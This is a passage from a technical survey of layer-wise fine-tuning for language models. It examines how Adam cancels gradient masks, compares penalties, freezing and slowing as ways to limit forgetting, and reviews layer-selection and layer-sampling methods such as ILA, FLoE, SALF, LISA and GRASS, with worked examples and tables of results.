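That is more protection than complete cancellation would allow. Some of it may be noise, since the average scores of the unprotected model had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points across training runs. If Adam's averages carried over from one subject to the next, each new mask would also have had a temporary effect. The masks could also have protected a few units through $\epsilon$. Ke and colleagues standardise the scores within each layer and apply the tanh function, so a unit five standard deviations above the mean has its gradient multiplied by only 0.00009. This acts like raising $\epsilon$ to about 0.0001, enough to stop many weights from moving much.

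A related method from the same group, in *Adapting a Language Model While Preserving its General Knowledge* (2023), also used Adam but masked only attention heads. The mask alone raised the average score on the new subjects' tasks from 76.40 to 77.11, but the experiment didn't measure retention directly. The method's normalisation is worth checking before reuse, because the printed formula takes the absolute value of the tanh, so a head one standard deviation below the mean gets as much protection as one equally far above it.

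Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) give the clearest sign of cancellation in *Balancing Speciality and Versatility*. They fine-tuned Chinese chat models with Adam and measured retention as the average score on general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Besides masking the whole model, they tried freezing everything except the MLPs in the second quarter of the layers. The table gives their results for a model with 13 billion weights trained on financial questions.

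| Method | Finance score | Retention score |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.3766 | 0.5201 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.4761 | 0.4009 |
| Soft mask on the whole model | 0.4752 | 0.4055 |
| Penalty for moving from the old weights | 0.4368 | 0.4404 |
| Most weights frozen | 0.4352 | 0.4912 |
| Most weights frozen, soft mask on the rest | 0.4351 | 0.4945 |

On its own, the soft mask prevented only 4% of the loss in retention and barely changed the finance score. Cancellation would produce this result, but so would scores close to zero for most units. The penalty prevented 33% of the loss and freezing prevented 76%, with almost the same finance score. Zhang and colleagues chose which part to train by comparing trial runs, which favours freezing here. But the same choice gave the best combined score on a larger model and on a different model family, without a new search.

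### Papers that noticed the problem

*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) reports a similar failure for methods that remove or shrink gradient components in directions important for old tasks. When a model learned a series of games with Adam, it forgot earlier games because Adam changed the modified gradients. The paper's solution is to modify Adam's output instead.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the problem more fully in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* and named it the "attenuate-then-adapt conflict". They trained a language model with 256 million weights on eight subjects. One test used what was essentially a soft mask, reducing each weight's gradient in proportion to its Fisher information. Their forgetting score, where lower is better, was 12.6 without protection and 10.9 when the scaled gradient entered both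 of Adam's averages. Using the scaled gradient in the first average and the original gradient in the second lowered the score to 9.7, while the reverse gave 11.8.

They also tested the mechanism directly, using a method that shrinks gradients in protected directions. They left the first average unchanged and reduced the second by the amount that cancellation would produce. Forgetting rose from 9.1 to 10.8, close to the 11.0 of the standard method. This is strong evidence that Adam's denominator can undo protection, but this effect doesn't explain all of their gains. Their change reduced forgetting by 1.8 under AdamW, but also by 0.9 under SGD with momentum, which has no second average to correct.

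Restoring the intended protection can also increase forgetting. On a sequence of subjects whose gradients overlapped heavily, protection at a fixed strength gave a forgetting score of 14.1, worse than the 13.2 with no protection. Reducing the strength when gradients overlapped lowered the score to 9.4. A scheme that has always run with its scaling factors cancelled therefore needs retuning once they take effect.

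### Slowing, penalising and freezing

Even when a factor works as intended, slowing a layer is a different kind of protection from penalising changes or freezing it. Take one weight $\theta$ that starts at its old value, 0. The new task's loss is $\tfrac12(\theta - 1)^2$, so its minimum is at 1. A quadratic penalty towards the old value changes the objective to

$$\tfrac12(\theta - 1)^2 + \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\,\theta^2$$

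and moves the minimum to $1/(1+\kappa)$. The table shows where the weight ends up under SGD with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Protection | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Learning rate × 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Penalty with $\kappa = 1$ | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Frozen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After 10 steps, lowering the learning rate keeps the weight closer to its old value than the penalty does. After 1,000 steps, the lower rate no longer protects the old value, while the penalty still holds the weight halfway between the old value and the new optimum. The protection a layer gets from a lower learning rate therefore depends on the length of the run.

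Slowing one layer's training can have a lasting effect if another layer can learn the same thing. Suppose the output is $a + b$, both weights start at 0, and the target is 1. Both weights have the same gradient at every step, so if $b$ has a tenth of $a$'s learning rate, it moves a tenth as far. The gradient is zero once $a + b = 1$, so training ends with $a \approx 0.91$ and $b \approx 0.09$. In a deep network, slowing one layer may similarly shift learning to other layers, but only to the extent that they can replace it.

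EWC applies the quadratic penalty to every weight, in proportion to its importance:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_{j,\text{old}})^2$$

Here $F_j$ is the weight's Fisher information on the old task. If it estimates the curvature of the old loss accurately and $\kappa = 1$, minimising this objective roughly minimises the old and new losses together. L2-SP ("starting point") replaces $F_j$ with one constant for all pretrained weights. The L2-LoRA method described earlier instead penalises the size of each layer's LoRA correction, with a strength that depends on the layer. For full fine-tuning, these penalties all require a stored copy of the old weights, and EWC also needs a Fisher value for each weight.

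Adam doesn't cancel these penalties, because they add a term to a weight's gradient instead of scaling the whole gradient. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that Adam divides the penalty's gradient by the same denominator as the rest, so during training the penalty pulls less on weights with large gradients. This doesn't move the minimum of the objective, but a short run may stop well before reaching it.

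A penalty can also hold back new learning. In Ke and colleagues' experiment, EWC reduced the average drop in score on earlier subjects from 1.14 points to 0.02, but the final average over all six subjects was 74.84, lower than the 76.36 with no protection. Freezing protects weights more firmly than a penalty does, but frozen weights can't adapt to the new task.

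## Turning scores into a freezing mask

Freezing a layer also saves memory and sometimes time. Building a freezing mask from importance scores requires choosing a cutoff in the ranking.

### Four ways to cut a ranking

Suppose that high-scoring layers train and the others freeze, as with a task score. There are four common rules:

- A fixed number: train the $k$ layers with the highest scores.
- A threshold: train every layer whose score is above a set value.
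- A share of the total: add layers from the top of the ranking until together they hold, say, 60% of the total score.
- A variance split: divide the ranking into two groups whose scores are as similar as possible within each group, and train the upper group.

Liu and Litman (2025), in *Efficient Layer-wise LLM Fine-tuning for Revision Intention Prediction*, used the variance split in a method called IR-Tuning, which tries every cut and keeps the one with the smallest sum of the two groups' variances. For the raw effects in the six-layer example (7, 6, 3, 2, 1 and 1 in order of size), the variances sum to 3.44 with one layer in the upper group, 0.94 with two, 3.11 with three, 4.25 with four and 5.36 with five. IR-Tuning would therefore train the top two layers, 3 and 4.

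| Rule | Setting | Layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | $k = 2$ | 3, 4 |
| Fixed number | $k = 3$ | 3, 4, 5 |
| Threshold | Above the equal share, 0.167 | 3, 4 |
| Threshold | Above 0.08 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Share of the total | 60% | 3, 4 |
| Share of the total | 75% | 3, 4, 5 |
| Variance split | One split | 3, 4 |
| Variance split | Second split, within the upper group | 4 |

All four rules can pick layers 3 and 4 because there is a wide gap below them. The rules differ more when the scores have no clear gap. Choosing a fixed number of layers keeps memory use predictable and depends only on the ranking, but it trains $k$ layers regardless of how many matter. A threshold depends on the units of the score. A share of the total adapts to how concentrated the scores are, but a nonlinear transformation of the scores can change which layers it selects. For example, taking square roots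 preserves the ranking but lowers the share held by layers 3 and 4 to just under 50%, so the 60% rule adds layer 5.

The variance split has no cutoff to tune, but it always divides the layers into two groups, even when their scores don't form two clusters. With 32 evenly spaced scores, it would select exactly half the layers for training.

Liu and Litman fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion weights to recognise why a writer had revised a sentence. Their method, IR-Tuning, splits the layers by gradient norm at every step and puts LoRA adapters on the group with the higher norms. They tested each model on two datasets, and IR-Tuning had a higher F1 score (an average of precision and recall) than a method that trained a fixed eight layers in five of the six comparisons. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it scored 50.2 on student essays and the fixed method scored 42.2. But they list the number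 of layers IR-Tuning trained only as "dynamic", so it may have done better because it trained more than eight. LoRA on all layers scored higher than IR-Tuning in all six comparisons.

### Close scores

A mask can turn a small difference in score into the difference between training a layer and freezing it. In the six-layer example, layers 2 and 5 have effects of 2 and 3 percentage points. Square-root multipliers would train them at 0.83 and 1.01 times the base rate, whereas a top-3 mask freezes layer 2 and trains layer 5. If a new set of prompts swapped the two effects, each multiplier would change by less than 0.2, but the mask would train layer 2 and freeze layer 5. Layers 1 and 6 are tied, so which of them a top-5 mask trains would depend on how the code sorts ties.

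In *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) found that a small change in threshold could remove nearly all of a method's benefit. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT, a model with 34 layers, on number theory problems and computed the difference between the tuned and original weights. They then multiplied this difference by a constant and added it to selected layers of the original model, without further training.

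The scores came from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a layer's hidden states into many features. For each feature, Lei and colleagues divided its average activation on number theory by its average activation on other subjects. A layer's score is the highest ratio among its features. The table gives the effect on number theory accuracy as a z-score, which is the improvement over the original model divided by the standard error of that improvement. Values above 1.96 are statistically significant.

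| Layers edited | Number of layers | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 3.5 | 17 | 2.33 |
| Score of at least 4.0 | 14 | 3.41 |
| Score of at least 4.5 | 11 | 0.73 |
| Score of at least 4.0, without layers 30–32 | 11 | 3.22 |

Accuracy was 29.6% before editing and 39.4% with the threshold at 4.0. It was about 36.2% at 3.5 and 31.7% at 4.5, calculated from the z-scores. With 540 problems, the difference between 4.0 and 4.5 is unlikely to be noise, but the difference between 4.0 and 3.5 could be. Raising the threshold from 4.0 to 4.5 removed layers 14, 15 and 24. The number of layers removed doesn't explain the drop in accuracy, since removing three other layers made little difference.

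Lei and colleagues conclude that the threshold separates specialised layers from the rest. The result comes from one model and mostly one subject, and it may not carry over to gradient training. Fine-tuning had changed all the layers together, so leaving out the changes to some layers could make the changes to the others less useful. If layers 14, 15 and 24 had been frozen from the start, the remaining layers could have learned to compensate.

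### ILA: learning the mask from a trial run

Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to learn the mask itself in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, instead of measuring importance first and then applying a cutoff. Alignment here means teaching a pretrained model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Their method, ILA, treats each weight matrix as a separate "layer", so Llama 2-7B has 225 of them, seven in each of its 32 transformer layers plus the output head.

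ILA works in two stages. In the first, an ordinary LoRA run continues until the loss barely changes. In the second, the original weights and the LoRA matrices stay fixed while a gate on each correction trains:

$$W_i = W_{0,i} + q_i\,\frac{\alpha}{r} B_i A_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_i}}$$

The gate $q_i$ ranges from 0, which removes the correction to matrix $i$, to 1, which keeps all of it. Gradient descent adjusts the scores $s_i$ to lower the task loss. Shi and colleagues then rank the matrices by score, freeze the lowest 25%, and start a new run from the pretrained weights.

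They define the mask as binary, with a limit on how many matrices it can keep, but they train a version with continuous gates and no limit. They get the zeros and ones by cutting the ranking at 75%, which fixes the number of matrices kept.

The starting value of the scores also matters. If the first stage had converged exactly, a gate at 1 would have no gradient, because training would already have found the best size for each correction. A starting score of 4 puts every gate at 0.98, and a score of 1 puts it at 0.73, so the second stage mostly measures which corrections reduce the loss when restored to full size. Of the matrices in the top 75% under either starting value, 78% were in the top 75% under both.

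Shi and colleagues found a higher overlap, of 89% to 93%, between three alignment datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 52,000 examples, on Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B. Two random selections of the same number of matrices would overlap by 60%, so 90% can sound more impressive than it is. At 90% overlap, about 84% of the matrices frozen for one dataset would also be frozen for another, compared with 25% by chance. This is strong agreement, about as high as between random seeds on a single dataset.

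Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that different alignment datasets teach similar skills. The scores could also reflect something about the model that has little to do with alignment. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two sets of maths reasoning examples gave an overlap of 86%, but they don't compare reasoning with alignment on the same model, a comparison that would help separate the two explanations.

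This stability reduces the compute ILA needs. One ranking can be reused across several datasets, and the ranking a quarter of the way through the first stage overlapped with the final one by 91%. The second stage took 11 minutes. Rankings from Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B overlapped by only about 70%, so it's safer to compute a new one for each model.

Freezing the lowest-scoring quarter of layers improved results slightly. Shi and colleagues tested three models on the 10,000-example dataset, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Across the six comparisons, MMLU accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.2 points, and the MT-Bench score, a grade out of 10 that GPT-4o gives to conversations, rose by 0.1 to 0.3. They repeated each evaluation three times, but this doesn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. The paper reports MT-Bench scores of both 4.33 and 4.15 for what appears to be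 the same Llama 2-7B setup, which gives a sense of how noisy the scores are.

The comparison with simpler masks is more useful. On Llama 2-7B, LoRA on every matrix scored 44.6% on MMLU. Freezing the same number of matrices as ILA at random gave 44.2% and 44.0% in two draws, freezing the first ones gave 44.0%, and freezing the last ones gave 44.6%. ILA gave 45.8%. Since freezing alone didn't help in this test, the gain came from the choice of matrices. This is better evidence for selection than most layer-wise papers offer, though it covers only one model and one dataset.

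Training only the critical matrices preserved most of the results. The table shows Mistral-7B with LoRA on the same dataset. HellaSwag tests common sense, and Vicuna is another set of conversations that GPT-4o grades.

| Matrices trained | MMLU (%) | HellaSwag (%) | Vicuna | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61.95 | 62.90 | 6.25 | 4.68 |
| 75% | 62.14 | 62.98 | 6.42 | 4.87 |
| 30% | 61.89 | 62.79 | 6.27 | 4.75 |
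| 20% | 61.83 | 62.16 | 6.12 | 4.53 |
| 10% | 62.09 | 61.94 | 5.99 | 4.39 |

Training 30% of the matrices gave about the same scores as training all of them. Below 30%, conversation scores fell while MMLU scores hardly changed, which makes sense because MMLU mostly tests knowledge the model already had. The paper doesn't test randomly selected matrices at these smaller sizes, so a different 30% might have done as well.

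On maths reasoning, freezing 25% raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 77% to 79% on one test and from 13.3% to 16.7% on another, a gain of one problem out of 30.

### Two other selection rules

*FLoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a trial run with adapters on every layer. It then looks for original weights that the adapted model could do without, using Fisher information to estimate how much removing a weight would hurt the new task. A budget limits how important the removed weights can be, in total, to the base model. A layer that loses many original weights gets a high score, on the reasoning that its adapter must contribute much of what the layer does for the new task. The final run restores the original weights and trains adapters only on the highest-scoring layers.

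With adapters on 8 of the 32 layers of Llama 2-7B, FLoE raised MMLU accuracy from 38.8% to 46.5%, and full fine-tuning raised it to 49.9%. FLoE therefore achieved 69% of the gain from full fine-tuning, while the same adapters on all 32 layers achieved 63%. FLoE's final accuracy was 93.1% of full fine-tuning's, but the model's accuracy before fine-tuning was already 78% of that level.

The choice of layers contributed little of this. With 12 to 26 layers, FLoE scored 0.03 to 0.9 points higher on MMLU than the better of random selection and selection by weight size, and there was only one random draw. The reported time savings also include about two minutes for scoring but leave out the trial run. Adapting every layer on the trial's dataset took over five hours. The trial run is worthwhile only if several later runs reuse the scores.

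Semantic-aware layer freezing (SALF) chooses which layers to freeze separately for each training example. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Semantic-Aware Layer-Freezing Approach to Computation-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measure the cosine distance $d_l$ between the hidden state after layer $l$ and a vector that represents the correct next token. The layer's gain is $d_{l-1} - d_l$, or how much closer it brings the hidden state to that vector. SALF finds the layer with the largest gain, freezes everything below it and trains the rest.

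The mask is therefore always a block at the top of the network, which saves the most time but can freeze important layers. If the six-layer scores were gains, SALF would train layers 4 to 6 and freeze layer 3, which has the second-highest score. (The main text of the paper says that the chosen layer trains, but one of its diagrams shows it frozen, so anyone reproducing SALF should check the code.)

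Gu and colleagues compared SALF with LoRA on the top half of the layers, using about the same computing resources for each. Averaged over five classification tasks, SALF had a higher F1 score on four models from the Qwen2 and Llama-3 families (0.73 to 0.80, against 0.68 to 0.71 for LoRA) and a slightly lower one on two Gemma 2 models. LoRA on all layers averaged 0.30 on Llama-3-8B and scored 0.03 on one eight-way task, well below what guessing would score. This suggests its learning rate was too high, so the results don't show that training every layer is harmful. SALF also failed on a yes-or-no task with Llama-3-8B, where its score of 0.399 is what a model gets by always giving the more common answer.

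### Choosing the number of layers

There is no standard value of $k$. FLoE's best number was 8 layers for general and medical questions, 20 for law and 24 for grade-school maths. In Zuo and colleagues' experiment with Chinese instructions, perplexity kept falling as more layers were trained, up to all of them. A practical approach is to take the largest $k$ that fits in memory as the maximum, score the layers on several sets of prompts, and try two or three sizes on validation data. If the cut falls between layers with similar scores, it's better to move it to the nearest large gap in the scores. Each size also needs a comparison with the same number of randomly chosen layers.

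A mask can also freeze only some of the weights in each layer. *GEM* divides a budget of trainable weights among layers in proportion to their scores, then trains the highest-ranked weights in each. With the six-layer scores and a budget of one million weights, this method would train 350,000 weights in layer 4 and 50,000 in layer 1. GEM's own score is higher for layers whose gradient signal is spread over many weights, because a layer with a concentrated signal needs only a few trainable weights.

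### What freezing saves

A frozen layer needs no weight gradients and no AdamW averages. Each transformer layer of Llama 2-7B has about 200 million weights, so freezing one during full fine-tuning saves 1.6 gigabytes of averages at 32-bit precision. Freezing a layer saves much less memory with LoRA, because the adapters are small.

Time works differently. For each layer, the backward pass computes the gradient of the weights and the gradient of the layer's inputs, which the layer below needs. Freezing removes the first calculation. It removes the second only if no layer further down is training. As a rough guide, count the forward pass through a layer as one unit of computation and each of the two gradient calculations as another. LoRA already skips most of the weight-gradient work, since the large matrices are frozen. For a 32-layer model, ignoring the embeddings, output head and the adapters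 themselves, this gives:

| Layers trained | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 96 units | 64 units |
| 25–32 | 48 units | 40 units |
| 1 and 26–32 | 72 units | 64 units |

Both masks leave eight layers trainable, but swapping one late layer for layer 1 halves the time saved in full fine-tuning and removes almost all of it with LoRA. Many of the scores described earlier rank the first layers highly, so masks built from them may save little time.

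Shi and colleagues' measurements fit this. Training 30% of the matrices in full fine-tuning cut memory by 59% but time per step by 23%, which matches the rough count if the selected matrices reach down to the lowest layers. With LoRA, memory fell by 13% and time by 11%, probably because fewer adapters had to run.

SALF's reported savings average 34% to 64%, depending on the setting. They are calculated from the number of layers the backward pass skips, not from measured training time. Under LoRA, the backward pass is about half of the work by this count, so a 48% saving in the backward pass would shorten training by about 24%. IR-Tuning needs gradient norms from frozen layers to decide whether to train them again, so the backward pass can't stop early on any step that updates all the scores.

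### Faults in masks

The most common mistake is to freeze a layer by setting its gradients to zero. PyTorch's AdamW skips a weight only if its gradient is absent. If the gradient is zero, the optimiser still applies weight decay and momentum.

With Shi and colleagues' decay coefficient of 0.1 and their full fine-tuning rate of 0.00001, weight decay shrinks a supposedly frozen weight by 0.1% over 1,000 steps. At their LoRA rate of 0.001, the weight shrinks by 9.5%. If a trained adapter is frozen this way, $A$ and $B$ both shrink, so their product, the adapter's correction, shrinks by 18%. When the weights are stored at 16-bit precision, the change at each step is often lost to rounding, so the drift may appear only in 32-bit runs.

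If the layer was training before the freeze, momentum keeps moving its weights afterwards, because the average gradient fades over tens of steps instead of dropping to zero at once. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, this extra movement adds up to about nine times the last step before the freeze.

Freezing a layer properly means setting `requires_grad` to false for its weights, clearing any gradients left from earlier steps, and leaving the weights out of the optimiser. Comparing the weights after training with a copy saved beforehand is a reliable test, because the two should be identical to the last bit. The table lists signs of improper freezing and other faults.

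| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| All weights in a frozen layer shrink by the same percentage | Zero gradients with weight decay |
| A layer moves briefly after freezing, then stops | Leftover momentum |
| Memory doesn't fall | The code masks gradients after computing them, or the optimiser still holds averages for frozen layers |
| Memory falls but time doesn't | An early layer or the embeddings are training, or a memory-saving option requests gradients for the embeddings' output |
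| Frozen embeddings change | They share their weights with a trainable output head |
| The number of trainable weights is wrong | An inverted mask, or normalisation weights left trainable |
| The trained layers are all one position off | The scores number layers from 1 and the code from 0 |
| The least important layers train | The score is one where low values mean high importance, such as cosine similarity |

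## Updating a random sample of layers, as LISA does

A fixed freezing mask can freeze a layer that turns out to matter for the task. Layer sampling changes the mask every few steps, so any layer can eventually train, and it keeps most of the memory saving. LISA (Layerwise Importance Sampled AdamW) is an influential version for language models. Despite its name, it doesn't measure each layer's importance, and it omits the correction that importance sampling requires.

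### The algorithm and its motive

For a model with $L$ layers between the embeddings and the output head, Pan and colleagues repeat four steps:

1. Freeze everything except the embeddings and the output head.
2. Pick $\gamma$ of the $L$ layers at random and unfreeze them.
3. Run AdamW for $K$ steps.
4. Go back to step 1 and draw again.

With $\gamma = 2$ and 32 layers, each layer trains for 1/16 of the run on average, or 100 steps out of 1,600. The embeddings and head train at every step.

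The idea came from LoRA runs on GPT-2 and Llama 2-7B. The embeddings or the output head had much larger weight norms than the layers in between, often by a factor of hundreds, while full fine-tuning showed no such gap. Pan and colleagues wanted to imitate LoRA's pattern without its low-rank limit. One way would be to multiply each layer's learning rate by $\tilde w_l / w_l$, its weight norm under LoRA divided by its norm under full fine-tuning. Training the layer at the full rate for that fraction of the time gives the same average rate:

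$$p_l = \frac{\tilde w_l}{w_l}$$

This would give each layer its own score, but the middle layers all had small norms, so Pan and colleagues set the probability to 1 for the embeddings and head and to $\gamma / L$ for every other layer. The method therefore ignores any measured differences between the middle layers, and they list the uniform sampling among its limitations. The norms would also have been a weak basis for a score, because they measure how large a layer's weights are, not how much training them helps.

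### Memory and benchmark results

LISA's main attraction when it appeared in 2024 was that it could update every weight in the model with about as much memory as LoRA. On Llama 2-7B, full fine-tuning used 59 GB of memory, while LISA with two middle layers and LoRA at rank 128 each used 23 GB. A LISA training step was about 2.9 times as fast as a full fine-tuning step and 1.5 times as fast as a LoRA step. The table gives MT-Bench scores after instruction tuning.

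| Model | Before training | LoRA | LISA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 1.25 | 1.90 | 2.57 | 2.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.32 | 4.41 | 4.85 | 4.64 |
| Llama 2-7B | 3.29 | 4.45 | 4.94 | 4.75 |
| Llama 2-70B | 5.19 | 6.10 | 6.72 | 6.25 |

LISA scored highest of the three methods on all four models. On grade-school maths with the largest model, however, it scored 61.1%, above LoRA's 59.4% but below full fine-tuning's 67.1%. Its lead over LoRA was largest on writing and the humanities and much smaller on code and maths. Picking the layers with three different random seeds changed each smaller model's MT-Bench score by at most 0.05, so it seems to matter little which layers are sampled when.

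Later comparisons were less favourable to LISA. Tian and colleagues found that, with Llama 2-7B, LISA averaged 56.6% on six arithmetic benchmarks and LoRA at rank 256 averaged 59.1%. In *MISA*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) also found that LISA scored slightly below LoRA on maths with both of their models, although it scored 3.4 points higher on commonsense questions with Llama-3-8B.

LISA's memory advantage also depends on vocabulary size, because the embeddings and head always train. On Llama-3-8B, Liu and colleagues measured 56.3 gigabytes for LISA and 35.7 for LoRA. Llama 3's vocabulary is four times the size of Llama 2's, so its embeddings and head together hold about as many weights as five of its layers. Training the embeddings also requires the backward pass to reach the bottom of the network at every step. On Llama 2-7B, the backward pass took 84 milliseconds with LISA and 43 with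 BAdam, which trains one layer at a time in a fixed cycle.

Always training the embeddings and head may not be necessary. Liu and colleagues' sampling method, MISA, leaves both frozen during fine-tuning, yet with Llama-3-8B it scored 0.7 points higher than LISA on commonsense questions and 2.9 points higher on maths.

### What importance sampling requires

In statistics, importance sampling estimates a total from a few of its parts. It picks large parts more often and then corrects for having done so. For layers, let $\pi_l$ be the inclusion probability, the chance that layer $l$ is among those that train. The corrected gradient is

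$$\hat g_l = \begin{cases} g_l / \pi_l & \text{if layer } l \text{ trains} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Its average over draws is $\pi_l \cdot g_l / \pi_l = g_l$, so under plain SGD the expected step is the same as when every layer trains. This is what it means for the estimate to be unbiased. Its variance, which measures how far a single draw typically lands from that average, is

$$V = \sum_l \|g_l\|_2^2 \left(\frac{1}{\pi_l} - 1\right)$$

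Suppose the inclusion probabilities must sum to $\gamma$, the number of layers that fit in memory. At the minimum of $V$, a small increase in any $\pi_l$ must reduce $V$ by the same amount, so $\|g_l\|_2^2/\pi_l^2$ is equal for all layers. This gives

$$\pi_l = \gamma\,\frac{\|g_l\|_2}{\sum_k \|g_k\|_2}$$

with any value above 1 set to 1 and the rest of the budget shared among the other layers. The best inclusion probabilities are therefore proportional to the gradient norms. The table treats the six-layer scores as gradient norms and trains two layers at a time.

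| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Uniform probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Best probability | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Correction, $1/\pi_l$ | 10 | 5 | 1.67 | 1.43 | 3.33 | 10 |

The variance is 0.50 with uniform probabilities and 0.25 with the best ones, but this advantage depends on up-to-date gradient norms. If layer 1's norm rose to 0.35 while its probability stayed at 0.10, the variance would be 1.33, compared with 0.74 for uniform sampling.

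Importance sampling in this sense uses the scores to reduce noise, without making the average update to important layers any larger. Layer 4 trains seven times as often as layer 1, but its gradient is multiplied by a correction a seventh as large, so the average update matches that of ordinary training.

Without the correction, the expected step for layer $l$ under plain SGD is $-\eta\,\pi_l\, g_l$, so the inclusion probability multiplies the learning rate. LISA makes no correction. When it trains two of 32 layers at a time, this is equivalent on average to a multiplier of 1/16 for the middle layers and 1 for the embeddings and head. Pan and colleagues wanted the average rates to differ, and omitting the correction makes LISA a randomised learning-rate scheme rather than importance sampling.

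### The correction under Adam

Correcting for LISA's sampling would mean multiplying the sampled layers' gradients by 16, but Adam cancels a constant factor on a layer's gradients. Those layers would instead need a learning rate 16 times as high, which could easily make training unstable. In practice, researchers tune one rate for the whole method. For maths, Tian and colleagues trained LISA at 0.00005 and full fine-tuning at 0.00001. Compared with full fine-tuning, LISA's middle layers in a 32-layer model therefore train at about a third of the rate on average, and its embeddings and head at five times the rate.

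Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Masked Gradient Descent*, tested the correction by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base, which has 12 layers, on the eight language tasks of the GLUE benchmark. One version of LISA multiplied the gradients of the sampled layers by $L/\gamma$. Another drew layers without replacement, so every layer trained once before any layer trained again.

| Method | Average GLUE score |
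|---|---|
| LISA | 85.75 |
| With scaled gradients | 85.39 |
| Without replacement | 85.90 |
| Without replacement, with scaled gradients | 86.18 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.55 |

Scaling lowered the score by 0.36 in one comparison and raised it by 0.28 in the other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two changes work best together, but Adam should cancel the scaling, so these differences look more like noise than an interaction. Three-quarters of the 0.36 drop came from the smallest task, where the two versions differed by six questions out of 277.

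Even a correction that Adam didn't cancel would be exact only for the first of the $K$ steps. After that, the weights have moved in a direction that depends on which layers are training. In the earlier example, where the weights $a$ and $b$ start at 0 and must add up to 1, training only $a$ for many steps removes the whole error. If $b$ is drawn next, its gradient is zero, although it was as large as $a$'s at the start. The order of the draws therefore determines which weight changes to fit the task.

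This also makes it harder to prove that layer sampling converges. Pan and colleagues' guarantee covers only convex losses, where every local minimum is a best solution, and neural networks' losses aren't convex. Liu and colleagues proved convergence for MISA with a non-convex loss, noisy gradients, Adam and any number of steps per draw. Their result shows that the gradient becomes small on average, but not that the model generalises well.

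GaLore saves memory by compressing each layer's gradients to a low rank, which always discards part of them and so biases the updates. *Unbiased Gradient Low-Rank Projection* (2025) corrects this bias by randomly selecting some layers for full-rank updates that compensate for the missing part. With Muon as the base optimiser, the expected update equals the one without compression. The full-rank updates make the method use more memory than GaLore at the same rank.

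### Drawing without replacement

There is better evidence for drawing without replacement than for scaling. Drawing two of 32 layers at a time without replacement trains every layer once in 16 draws. If the draws are independent, each layer has a 36% chance of being missed in all 16, so about 11 layers stay untrained.

In the GLUE experiment, drawing without replacement raised the average score both with and without scaling. Yang and colleagues also trained image classifiers from scratch, using SGD with momentum and updating a random half of the weight tensors in each epoch. Training the other half in the next epoch, instead of drawing again at random, raised accuracy from 90.8% to 91.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.1% to 65.3% on ImageNet. Training all the weights gave 92.2% and 69.1%.

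Their theory explains why the order helps. Leaving a layer out of a step causes an error, and these errors largely cancel over a full cycle because every layer gets equal treatment, whereas they accumulate with independent draws. In a simple regression with plain SGD and a decaying learning rate, the squared distance from the best solution after $t$ steps falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ when each cycle covers every weight, and to $1/t$ with independent masks. The proof doesn't cover Adam, but drawing without replacement takes no extra computation, so it is a sensible default.

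### GRASS: sampling by gradient norm

GRASS replaces LISA's equal probabilities with measured scores. It has five steps:

1. Run forward and backward passes on 150 batches without changing the weights, and record each layer's mean gradient norm per weight, $s_l$.
2. Turn the scores into sampling probabilities with a softmax, where the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the method favours high scores:

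$$p_l = \frac{e^{s_l/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

3. Draw $\gamma$ layers with these probabilities and train them for a set number of steps, 25 in the main experiments.
4. Update the scores of the layers that trained with a moving average, $s_l \leftarrow \alpha s_l^{\text{new}} + (1-\alpha)s_l$. The other layers keep their old scores.
5. Recompute the probabilities and draw again.

The table applies the softmax to the six-layer scores at three temperatures.

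| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score $s_l$ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| $\tau = 1$ | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| $\tau = 0.02$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At $\tau = 0.1$, layer 4 is 20 times as likely as layer 1 to be picked in a single draw, although its score is only seven times as high. A softmax responds to differences between scores, so the probabilities depend on the scores' units. If a model has 7 billion weights and a total gradient norm of 1, a typical gradient entry is about 0.00001. Score differences of that size would give every layer nearly the same probability at a temperature of 0.1. Anyone reusing the formula should normalise the scores first or choose a temperature to match them.

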